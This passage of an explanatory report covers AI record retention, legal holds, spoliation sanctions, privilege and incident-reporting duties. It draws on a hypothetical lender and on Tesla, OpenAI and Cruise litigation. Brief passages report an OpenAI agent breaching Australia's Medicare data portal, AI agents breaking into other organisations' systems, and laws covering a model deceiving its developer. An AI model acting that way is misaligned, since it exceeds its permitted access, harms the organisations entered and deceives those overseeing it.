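| Expiry of liability under the same directive | 10 years, or 25 if a slow-developing injury kept the person from suing in time | When the company put the product on the market, or supplied it after a substantial modification |

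The AI Act requires companies to keep logs for at least six months and for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, so a supervisor could argue that a lender needs to keep them longer than six months.

Even ten years can be too short for the technical file. If the ambulance software went on sale on 10 January 2028, its provider could discard the file on 10 January 2038. A patient harmed in 2036 could sue just before that date, and the provider might not learn of the lawsuit for weeks. Keeping the file for an eleventh year would solve this. The 25-year period is a bigger problem for a few products, such as software that helps hospitals set radiation doses. It could cause a cancer that appears 15 years later, when the provider may have destroyed the file.

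The Act also does not require a provider to keep a working copy of each version of its model. The lender's documents would show how it tested version 3.0, but nobody could rerun an application without the model itself. Credit-scoring models usually take up little storage, so the lender should save every version it uses.

### A lawful deletion before the claim

Financial services law may require the lender to keep its logs for longer, but suppose it deletes every entry after six months.

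- **17 March:** The model refuses the 62-year-old's application.
- **17 September:** A program that runs every night deletes the log entry. Nobody has complained yet.
- **10 November:** The newspaper publishes its story about older applicants.
- **2 December:** The applicant's lawyer writes to ask why the model refused the loan.

The lender still has its February tests and approval record, but it has lost the evidence that the gap before the first pension payment caused the refusal. It cannot check whether its refusal letter gave the right reason.

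The applicant has lost the same evidence, which may help the lender if the applicant bears the burden of proof. But some countries' discrimination laws shift that burden to the company once a claimant has shown facts that suggest discrimination, and the newspaper's figures might be enough to shift it.

In the United States, Regulation B generally requires lenders to keep consumer credit applications for 25 months after telling the applicant the result, but applicants have five years to sue under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. A lender that deletes a file as soon as the rule allows could face a claim almost three years later.

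### The duty to delete personal data

The lender can't keep everything for 25 years, because the GDPR prohibits companies from keeping data about identifiable people for longer than they need it. Two years of bank transactions can reveal an applicant's illnesses, religion and political donations, and a thief could steal those records at any time in those 25 years.

The GDPR sets no fixed retention period for personal data. It allows a company to keep data it needs to defend legal claims, even if the person asks for that data to be erased. However, the remote chance that a customer might sue does not justify keeping every detail about all customers. The lender needs a reason for keeping each type of data and for the length of time it is kept, and it should write these reasons down before any dispute begins. A court is much more likely to accept a deletion as routine if it followed a schedule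 that was already two years old.

### A schedule for the lender

Suppose applicants in the lender's country have three years to bring a discrimination claim. The lender could use a schedule like this one.

| Record | Keep for | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Full bank transactions and application form | 12 months | To investigate complaints and errors in the supplier's data |
| Short decision record: model inputs, dates and amounts of income, score, cut-off, version and the loan officer's action | 4 years | The three-year limit, plus a year for claims that arrive late |
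| Everything about a disputed decision | Until the dispute and any appeal end | To answer the claim |
| Working copies of the model, settings, test reports and approvals | 11 years after the last use or sale of that version | The AI Act's ten years, plus a margin |
| Hashes of log entries | 11 years | To check copies that other people still have |
| Monthly refusal rates by age, in groups too large to identify anyone | No limit | No longer personal data |

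The short decision record provides most of the evidence the lender needs. For the 62-year-old, it would include the last salary payment in October and the first pension payment in December, but not the payments to a doctor or a church. With this record, the lender could repeat its counterfactual test three years later. The lender should replace the applicant's name with a code and store the key separately. The record is still personal data, so the lender has to delete it after four years.

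The February test data is a harder case because an outsider can check the 11% figure only against records of real borrowers. The lender could keep a coded copy with only the fields the test used, and record why it still needs them.

Deleting entries would break the simple hash chain described earlier, since an auditor needs every entry to check it. The lender can avoid this by hashing each entry first and putting that hash in the chain:

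h(i) = H(h(i−1), H(e(i), s(i)))

Here s(i) is a string of secret random characters, which prevents anyone from guessing a short entry. After deleting e(i) and s(i), the lender keeps the inner hash so the auditor can still check the whole chain. If a small bank has its own copy of the entry, it can use the hash to confirm that the copy is genuine, as long as the lender's receipt for the score included the random characters.

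### When the duty to preserve begins

In the United States, the duty to preserve evidence can start before anyone sues. It begins when a party has notice that evidence is relevant to litigation, or should have known that it may be relevant to a future case. The New York Times and other publishers quote this standard in a motion for sanctions in their copyright suit against OpenAI (News Plaintiffs, 2026).

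One refused loan does not normally make a lawsuit likely, so the lender's September deletion would probably be fine. The duty to preserve records would probably exist by 10 November, when the newspaper accuses the lender of treating older people unfairly, and almost certainly by 2 December, when the lawyer's letter arrives. It might exist earlier if the lender's lawyers had started preparing a defence in August, because the lender would then struggle to argue that it did not expect a lawsuit when it deleted the records in September.

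The duty to preserve records also has limits. OpenAI (2025), opposing an order to preserve ChatGPT conversations, pointed out that a company does not have to keep every email or electronic document. The company's efforts have to be reasonable and proportionate to the case.

In the EU, procedural rules on preserving evidence vary by country. A company that deletes a log and then cannot disclose it may face a presumption under the Product Liability Directive that its product was defective. A supervisor can also order the company to keep particular records.

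### Legal holds on systems that delete automatically

A legal hold is an instruction to stop routine deletion of records that may matter to a lawsuit or investigation. Companies traditionally sent employees an email telling them not to throw anything away, but that email does not stop a program that deletes old log entries every night.

Suppose the lender stops its deletion program on the afternoon of 10 November. The oldest surviving entries are from 10 May. Version 3.0 was in use until 8 June, so the lender saves 30 days of that version's decisions, or about 1,200 refusals at 40 a day. If it stops the program three weeks later, it saves only nine days, or about 360 refusals. Those might include too few pensioners to show whether the model treated them unfairly.

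An engineer should therefore be able to stop deletion within hours. A workable procedure would be:

1. Pause all deletion of possibly relevant data, even if this temporarily keeps too much.
2. Identify what the case needs, such as refusals by version 3.0, the February tests and messages about older applicants.
3. Copy those records to a separate store that the deletion program cannot reach, then restart normal deletion for everything else.
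4. Ask the small banks and the data supplier to preserve their own records of the same decisions.
5. Check the next morning that the number of saved entries has not fallen.
6. Record who started the hold, what it covers and when, and end it when the dispute is over.

Backups and chat applications with disappearing messages need the same treatment. The third step matters for privacy, because a hold that covers every customer for years would keep the data that the deletion schedule is meant to remove.

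### Sanctions under Rule 37(e)

Spoliation is the loss or destruction of evidence that a party had a duty to preserve. In US federal courts, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers the loss of electronic evidence. It applies only if the party should have preserved the information, failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and cannot restore or replace it. The rule does not cover a log that a company never created.

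If the loss of information harms the other side's case, the court may order measures "no greater than necessary" to cure that harm. For example, it may let both sides tell the jury about the loss. The court can impose the harshest sanctions only if it finds that the party that lost the information intended to deprive the other side of it. It can then presume that the information was unfavourable to that party, tell the jury that it may or must presume so, or decide the case against that party.

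These harsher sanctions require intent, and carelessness is not enough, no matter how serious. Written confessions are rare, so courts usually infer intent from the circumstances. News Plaintiffs cite a 2025 appeals decision, *Hoffer v. Tellone*, under which the party seeking sanctions only has to show that intent was more likely than not.

Here is how the rule might apply if the applicant sued the lender in a federal court.

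| What the lender did | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Its program deleted the applicant's entry on 17 September, before anyone complained. | No sanction |
| It carelessly took three weeks to stop the program in November. | Measures to cure the harm, such as barring the lender from using the 360 remaining refusals as evidence that version 3.0 was fair |
| A manager told the engineers to leave the program running so that the refusals would disappear. | A presumption against the lender, or even losing the case |

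Violating a court's discovery order is a separate matter under Rule 37(b), which allows serious sanctions without that finding of intent.

### *Benavides v. Tesla*

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, in Key Largo, Florida. He looked away from the road to pick up his phone, and the car hit a parked vehicle and the couple standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, suffered severe injuries. McGee settled with Angulo and the Benavides Leon family, who then sued Tesla.

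The missing evidence was a "collision snapshot", which contained what the car's cameras had detected before the crash. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* that the car uploaded it to Tesla's servers immediately after the crash. Once Tesla's system confirmed receipt, the car marked its own copy for deletion, which was standard practice. Deleting the car's copy saves space, but it makes the company responsible for keeping and finding the one on its servers. A Tesla software engineer testified that somebody at the company had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the server copy too, but Tesla later said in court that the data had been on its servers all along.

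About two months after the crash, a police investigator took the car's Autopilot computer and media unit to a Tesla service centre. A technician gave him a drive of downloaded data and said it was corrupted. The technician later stated that he had never powered on the Autopilot computer, but Tesla withdrew this testimony after finding evidence that the computer had transmitted data that day. Turning on the computer was risky because it could start a software update and overwrite the snapshot.

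Tesla kept saying it didn't have the data. In 2024 the plaintiffs got the two units back from the police and hired a hacker known as greentheonly, who had experience with damaged Teslas. Tesla suggested powering on the Autopilot computer, but he objected and worked from a forensic copy. That October, he found the snapshot data within minutes, along with confirmation that Tesla had received it.

Tesla's lawyer, Joel Smith, said the company had been "clumsy" but had not hidden anything. He told the jury that the data helped Tesla because it showed an attentive driver would have had time to react. The plaintiffs used the same data to argue that the car had failed to warn McGee the road was ending.

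In the video the hacker made from the data, the car detects a vehicle about 170 feet away and later a pedestrian about 116 feet away. At roughly 62 mph, the speed given in 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), the car would cover those distances in about 1.9 and 1.3 seconds. Many drivers need more than a second just to start braking, so the detection distances alone give Tesla little support. Its better argument is that somebody watching the road could have seen the signs and reflectors at the end of it much earlier than the software detected the vehicle.

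In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and awarded about $243 million against it, about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. In February 2026 the judge refused to set the verdict aside, according to IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026). Tesla's appeal appears to be still pending. On 9 July, 快科技 reported, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. Based on Tesla's $43 million share, that limit would be about $129 million.

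Judge Beth Bloom did not find enough evidence that Tesla had intentionally withheld the data, and ordered it only to reimburse the plaintiffs for the cost of recovering it. The verdict was not a penalty for spoliation, though Tesla's behavior may still have influenced the jury. One person familiar with the company's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute probably had a significant impact. Tesla focused heavily on the dispute in its request for a new trial, while calling it irrelevant.

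But the jury also heard that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on a road it was not designed for, and saw what the recovered data showed about the crash. Nobody can tell how much of the $243 million, if any, was due to the missing data. If the data did help Tesla, the company also went years without using evidence in its favour.

### The ChatGPT logs in *The New York Times v. OpenAI*

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that they had used millions of its articles without permission. Part of the dispute is how often ChatGPT reproduces those articles, so the logs of users' conversations are important evidence. The newspaper wrote to OpenAI in January 2024, asking it to preserve the models' output, but OpenAI continued to delete conversations under its normal policies, including conversations that users had chosen to delete.

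In January 2025 the publishers asked the court to intervene. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang initially refused to order OpenAI to keep everything, but on 13 May she ordered it to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted" from then on.

OpenAI objected that the order made it break its promises to people who had nothing to do with the lawsuit. Users tell ChatGPT about their finances, relationships and business plans. OpenAI compared the order to stopping every Gmail user from deleting emails because a few might have copied an article. The publishers estimated that 0.006% of the data might be relevant, which OpenAI considered too high. OpenAI proposed preserving the conversations of particular users if the publishers had evidence against them. It also offered two random samples, one with and one without conversations that it would normally delete, to test whether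 the deleted ones were different. The publishers rejected this.

Privacy is a strong objection to keeping every conversation, but a much weaker one to keeping a random sample with the names removed. If 0.006% of conversations are relevant, a sample of 20 million should contain about 1,200 of them, with a margin of error of about 70. That is accurate enough to estimate how often ChatGPT reproduces the articles, without keeping billions of private conversations. But it works only if the sample includes conversations that users wanted to delete, and if nobody deletes or replaces any conversations after the sample is chosen.

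The order to keep everything later ended, and OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* that it restored users' control over their chats. The two sides then fought over a sample of 20 million conversations. OpenAI wanted to search the sample and hand over only the relevant conversations, but in January 2026 District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order to produce all of it, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. OpenAI had already produced a version with more than 19 billion redactions, but Judge Wang called it "unusable", so OpenAI had to produce another.

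In March, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over two more collections of logs, one of 78 million and one of 10 million. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026) quotes her finding that OpenAI's witness had not prepared properly and that his answers had obstructed the questioning. She postponed a decision on sanctions, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

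The publishers filed a broader motion for sanctions on 9 July. They allege that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations after the lawsuit began and compressed others so that nobody could search them. They say it continued deleting after the May 2025 order, and that it told the court it had no tools for searching its logs when it had already built some. They also say OpenAI replaced about 10% of the agreed sample. The two figures they give, 5% because of deletions and 731,402 conversations because of a processing error, add up to closer to 9%. Whether the total is 9% or 10%, the replacements could distort the sample if the missing conversations differed from the rest.

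The publishers want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample and to treat it as established that ChatGPT substantially reproduces their work. They also want the jury to hear about the deletions and want OpenAI to pay their costs. To show intent, they rely mainly on OpenAI's allegedly false statements about searching. If OpenAI could have searched for the publishers' articles before deleting anything, it will have a harder time explaining the deletions as unavoidable. But the publishers may not need to prove intent for every sanction, because they also accuse OpenAI of violating court orders.

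OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false" in a statement quoted in AsiaOne's *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026). In its August reply, it accused the publishers of seeking an "end run around proving their case" and said it had spent hundreds of hours and millions of dollars on producing evidence, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026) reports that OpenAI considers the disputed conduct routine for such a heavily contested case. The duty to preserve evidence applies to both sides, and OpenAI accuses the New York Times of deleting evidence of the newspaper's own use of OpenAI's models.

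The court does not appear to have ruled on the July motion yet. In March it found that OpenAI had obstructed the questioning of OpenAI's witness, but it did not find that OpenAI had deleted conversations to keep them from the publishers.

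## Disclosure, privilege and the risk of candid records

A company may regret having a damaging record that it is not allowed to delete. For example, if an engineer emails colleagues that a lender's model may treat pensioners unfairly, an applicant's lawyer can read that email to a court. Some lawyers therefore advise companies to write less down.

### The argument against candid records

"Candor is good for safety but terrible for litigation," VandeHei and Allen write. They expect companies' lawyers to push for less of it. The full argument has four premises, and people usually leave out the last:

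1. An honest record of a risk shows that the company could foresee the harm.
2. The company has to hand over the record in a lawsuit.
3. Juries punish companies that knew about a danger.
4. Without the record, the other side could not prove what the company knew.

The first premise is only partly right. In a negligence case, harm is foreseeable if a reasonable company would have foreseen it, so the lender could lose on this point even if it had written nothing down. The record adds proof of actual knowledge, which matters most for punitive damages. The second premise is largely correct, although privilege protects some documents.

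Some experimental evidence supports the third. In *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (2000), the economist W. Kip Viscusi reported that mock jurors tended to punish a company for weighing the cost of a safer design against the lives it would save. The lender should expect a similar reaction to its calculation that design C would cost about €10,700 for each older customer spared a wrongful refusal. But Viscusi's imaginary companies had gone ahead with the less safe design, so his results don't show that jurors would punish a company for finding a danger and removing it.

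### Executives' warnings in the Public Citizen suit

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. They want a judge to use California's law on unfair business practices to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

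Much of the nonprofits' evidence comes from the companies' own leaders. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* quotes a 2015 remark by OpenAI's Sam Altman that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world". It also cites the estimate by Anthropic's Dario Amodei of a roughly 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", and quotes a stock-market filing, made two days before the suit, in which Anthropic warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

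All these statements were public, so privilege and more careful emails would have made no difference. Anthropic also had little choice about the filing, because investors can sue a company that hides an important risk when it sells shares.

General warnings such as Amodei's estimate are weaker evidence than they sound, because they don't identify a defect in any model or connect one to an injury. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reported in September that lawyers were sceptical of suits that relied on such warnings to stop AI development. The nonprofits must also show that they lost money or property themselves. They say they had to divert resources from other work, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Their list of incidents in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems may help them more than the quoted warnings.

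No defendant had responded by the day after the filing, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). No court appears to have ruled since. The nonprofits are asking for a court order rather than damages, so a jury's anger is unlikely to matter.

### Stored chats and safety flags in the suits over deaths

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents found the conversations on his devices and sued OpenAI. Their *First Amended Complaint* alleges that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. The flags allegedly rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April.

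If OpenAI's logs contain those flags, they prove that its software detected signs of danger, but not that any employee saw them. The family can reply that a company that builds a detector but lets nobody act on its alerts has chosen not to know. The original logs matter to both sides because the scores in the complaint could have come from running the messages through OpenAI's moderation tool afterwards.

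The family also uses a system card against OpenAI. GPT-4o, the model Adam used, had scored 100% on a self-harm test that asked one question at a time. In August 2025, OpenAI published results from a harder test with several rounds of conversation, and GPT-4o scored 73.5%. This supports the candour argument because OpenAI improved its test and published an unflattering result, which the family then cited in its lawsuit. But the result suggests that the first test was too easy, which the family's experts could have found by testing the model themselves. It doesn't prove that OpenAI knew about the weakness in 2024.

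In another group of cases, the dispute is about a decision. In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI's systems had flagged the shooter's account eight months earlier, and the company closed it but did not tell the police, for which Altman has apologised. In *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, Bond (2026) reports victims' allegations that the safety team recommended alerting the police and that the department responsible for public relations overruled it. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, called it "absolutely false" that the department's head, Chris Lehane, was involved in the decision.

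A dated record of who made the decision, and why, could settle this. If OpenAI has one that supports Kwon, it may be the most valuable document in the company's defence. Without one, a jury would have to decide which witnesses to believe.

The flag itself still weakens OpenAI's defense. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that, in a case about a shooting at Florida State University, the company argues it could not have known what the gunman planned. That will be harder to argue about Tumbler Ridge. A company with no monitoring would avoid this problem, but victims could accuse it of failing to look.

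None of these cases appears to have reached a verdict. In February 2026 a California judge agreed to coordinate 12 wrongful-death suits, including the Raine case, and paused them until a trial judge was assigned (*ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026; MLex, *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court*, 2026). *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that four more people or families sued on 14 October and that their lawyers expect those cases to join the group. The families were still pursuing their cases in San Francisco on 1 December (KQED, *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*). In April a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a separate case about two deaths (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026).

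### Whether writing less would help

The fourth premise is the weakest. Former employees can testify about what a company knew, and customers keep copies of their complaints. Eight states sued OpenAI on the same day in October, and Bernard and Hendrix note that the suits cite warnings from whistleblowers. The states' main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety. OpenAI might have avoided that charge by being more candid in public, and staying silent internally would not help rebut it.

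Missing records can also count against a company, as they did in the Massachusetts case against Earnest. Withholding or deleting records can lead to a presumption of defect in the EU or sanctions in the United States.

These invented figures cover three cases for the lender, in which it records a danger and fixes it, records the danger but ignores it, or never notices it. The candour argument usually rests on comparing only the last two.

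| What the lender does | Yearly chance of a lawsuit | Cost if sued | Expected yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never tests for an age gap | 20% | €1 million | €200,000 |
| Records the gap and ignores it | 20% | €3 million | €600,000 |
| Records the gap and corrects it | 5% | €1.5 million | €75,000 |

The argument is right about the first two rows, because a lender that does not intend to act on its tests is legally safer without them. But if the lender can correct the gap for less than €125,000 a year, testing costs it less than not testing. Above that amount, not testing saves the lender money at the expense of its older customers.

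A record of a fix is strong evidence in an American negligence case and makes punitive damages less likely, but under the EU's product liability directive it helps only if the fix made the product safe. Like a recorded fix, a warning about risk does not guarantee a defence. VandeHei and Allen expect the AI companies to argue that they spoke about dangers often and worked hard to protect users. The companies will need records of what they did to protect users.

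Staff can report a problem candidly without arguing the other side's case. "The model would have refused 19% of the over-70s who repaid" is better than "we discriminate against pensioners", because it states a fact without adding a legal conclusion that the analyst may have got wrong. The report should also name the person who will act on the figure, and that person should record what they did.

### What lawyer-client privilege covers

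In the United States, attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get or give legal advice. It doesn't protect the underlying facts. In *Upjohn v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court explained that a client may refuse to reveal what they told their lawyer about an event, but not what they know about the event.

A related rule, the work-product doctrine, protects material that a party or its lawyer prepares because they expect a lawsuit. A court can still order disclosure of the factual parts if the other side has a substantial need for them and cannot reasonably get the equivalent elsewhere.

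| The lender's document | Probably protected? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| February test report | No | It was a routine business test. |
| Email asking a lawyer whether the age gap is legal | Yes | It asks for legal advice. |
| The February report, attached to that email | No | Sending a report to a lawyer does not change what it is. |
| Engineers' discussion copied to a lawyer who never replies | No | Nobody asked for legal advice. |
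| Analysis that the lender's lawyer orders in December to prepare the defence | Yes | It is work product, unless the lender relies on it in court. |

The last row involves the same trade-off as Workday's bias tests, because a company can't normally use privileged tests to defend itself while withholding them from the other side.

Hiring an investigator through a law firm may not be enough to keep the investigator's report privileged. After a data breach in 2019, Capital One had its lawyers commission a report from Mandiant, a security company that already worked for the bank. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank to hand over the report, because it would have needed a similar one even without lawsuits. The lender would do better to run an ordinary engineering review, which it expects to disclose, and keep its lawyers' analysis separate.

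Privilege rules differ between European countries. In *Akzo Nobel* (2010), the EU Court of Justice held that privilege in competition investigations does not cover advice from in-house lawyers. A company should not assume that the AI Office will treat such advice as privileged.

### AI prompts and deleted training data

People often tell a chatbot things that they would not put in an email. In *United States v. Heppner*, a criminal defendant used Claude to analyse the possible charges and his defence, then gave the results to his lawyer. The court held that neither privilege nor the work-product doctrine protected the results. The defendant had used Claude without his lawyer's direction, according to Morrison Foerster's *Algorithms as Exhibit A* (2026).

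*Warner v. Gilbarco* reached the opposite result. An employee who was suing without a lawyer used ChatGPT to draft documents and plan her case. The court protected that material as work product because she was in effect her own lawyer. It also called AI platforms "tools, not persons", so using one did not count as showing her work to the other side. But the court didn't address whether she had used a version without confidentiality protections, which had mattered in *Heppner*.

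A manager at the lender who asks a public chatbot how to explain the age gap is much closer to Heppner than to Warner, because the manager is not preparing a lawsuit and no lawyer asked for the work. An executive who pastes the lawyer's advice into the chatbot could lose the privilege that the advice already had. The lender's opponents face similar risks, since the rejected applicant may have used a chatbot to write the complaint. Morgan Lewis' *Evolving Discovery Strategies for the AI Era* (2026) advises companies to consider asking for their opponents' chats where these are relevant and the request is proportionate.

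In the copyright litigation over its training data, OpenAI said it had deleted two data sets of pirated books because it was no longer using them, then claimed that its reasons were privileged. In November 2025 Judge Wang ordered it to hand over internal messages about the deletion. She found that most of the disputed Slack messages contained no request for legal advice, and held that OpenAI had put its own beliefs at issue by claiming to have acted in good faith.

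OpenAI said it would appeal. The finding about the Slack messages applies a familiar rule, while the good-faith finding goes further and is easier to dispute. Whatever the outcome of the appeal, a company should agree on its reason for deleting data before giving that reason to a court.

### Repairs after an injury

Companies sometimes fear that fixing a fault will look like an admission. Under Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, if the lender corrects its income calculator in December, an applicant refused in March cannot use the correction to prove that the lender was at fault or the model defective.

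The rule has several gaps:

- The applicant can use the correction for other purposes, such as proving that it was feasible, if the lender disputes that.
- It covers only measures taken after the injury. If one of the small banks keeps the old version until February, someone it refuses in January can use the lender's December correction.
- It doesn't stop disclosure, and many courts do not apply it to the investigation that led to the repair. The lender may therefore have to defend its analysis of the fault even when the correction itself stays out of the trial.

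California's state courts do not apply their version of the rule to strict liability claims, under *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974). The Raine family's suit includes strict liability claims, so the family may be able to use as evidence the safeguards that OpenAI added to ChatGPT after Adam's death. The EU directive stops a court from finding a product defective solely because a better version or an update came later, but it doesn't exclude the update as evidence.

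A company that postpones a repair for legal reasons takes the larger risk, because any further injury would happen after it knew about the fault.

### Trade secrets

A trade secret does not justify refusing disclosure altogether. An American court can issue a protective order that limits who may see a document and what they may do with it. The lender's lawyers might let the applicant's expert, but not the applicant or a competitor, examine the model on a computer with no internet connection.

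A document is harder to keep secret once a party uses it in court, because the public has a right to follow the case. In December 2026 a California judge ordered the release of the Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations with ChatGPT, according to The Canadian Press (*U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026). OpenAI had tried to keep them secret (Global News, *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret*).

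The lender should claim secrecy only for what a competitor could use, such as the exact weight of each input. Refusal rates by age are embarrassing, but they would not help anyone copy the model. A judge who finds every page marked "confidential" is less likely to believe the claims that matter.

### Deadlines for reporting an incident

Some laws require a company to describe an incident before it has finished investigating.

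| | AI Act, Article 73 | SB 53, California | NHTSA's standing general order, as amended in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who reports** | Providers of high-risk systems | Developers of frontier models | Makers and operators of vehicles with automated driving or certain driver-assistance systems |
| **To whom** | The market surveillance authority where the incident happened | California's Office of Emergency Services | NHTSA |
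| **What counts** | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | Mainly death or injury from a stolen or uncontrolled model, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases of a model deceiving its developer | Crashes above certain thresholds, such as hitting a pedestrian |
| **Usual deadline** | 15 days after becoming aware | 15 days after discovery | 5 days after notice of a serious crash |
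| **Other deadlines** | 10 days for a death; 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Monthly for less serious crashes of automated vehicles |

New York's RAISE Act will give developers 72 hours from January 2027.

Article 73 has formally applied since August 2026, but as with the right to an explanation, it is doubtful whether it has any effect before December 2027. If it did, the lender might have to report its age gap as a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. If the lender first learned of the problem from the newspaper story of 10 November, it would have until 25 November to report it.

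The provider may send an incomplete report first and finish it later. It must also investigate. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not change the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, so the lender should save a copy of the faulty version before correcting anything. Its first report should separate what it has confirmed from what it is still checking and give a date for the next update, because a confident early explanation may turn out to be wrong, and the other side will have a record of it.

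### The cost of a late or incomplete account

On 2 October 2023 a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise met regulators the next day. According to Quinn Emanuel, the law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before that afternoon's meeting with California's motor vehicle department. The staff at the meetings did not mention it. They had meant to rely on the video to show it, but poor internet connections interrupted the playback.

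Three weeks later, the department suspended Cruise's driverless permits. One reason it gave was that Cruise had misrepresented the safety of its technology. Cruise also left the dragging out of its written crash reports to NHTSA. The company later agreed to pay $1.5 million to NHTSA, $500,000 to resolve a federal criminal case over a false report, and $112,500 to another California regulator.

The suspension did far more damage. Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country, its chief executive resigned, and it cut about a quarter of its staff. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing the cost and growing competition, so the incomplete account was not the only reason for that decision. Cruise's logging had worked well, and one sentence about the dragging would have made its account much more complete. Waymo, by contrast, told NHTSA about its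 Santa Monica collision on the day it happened.

OpenAI's delay in Australia was much longer. One of its agents breached a data portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, in June 2026, but the government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The nonprofits suing in San Francisco now list the breach among their examples.

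None of the deadlines in the table would clearly have required OpenAI to tell Australia. SB 53 covers few incidents without death or injury, and its reports go to California. A company that reports only when a statute requires it could comply fully and still face a government asking why it heard nothing for three months. A company should also tell the organisation whose systems its AI entered, since that organisation may need to fix the vulnerability.

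An incomplete account also gives regulators a reason to ask for the records behind it. Later in October 2026, after demanding safety records from OpenAI and Anthropic, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, as Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. The demands do not mean that either company broke the law. Both can withhold privileged documents, but they would normally have to list what they are withholding and why. The incident logs are unlikely to be privileged.
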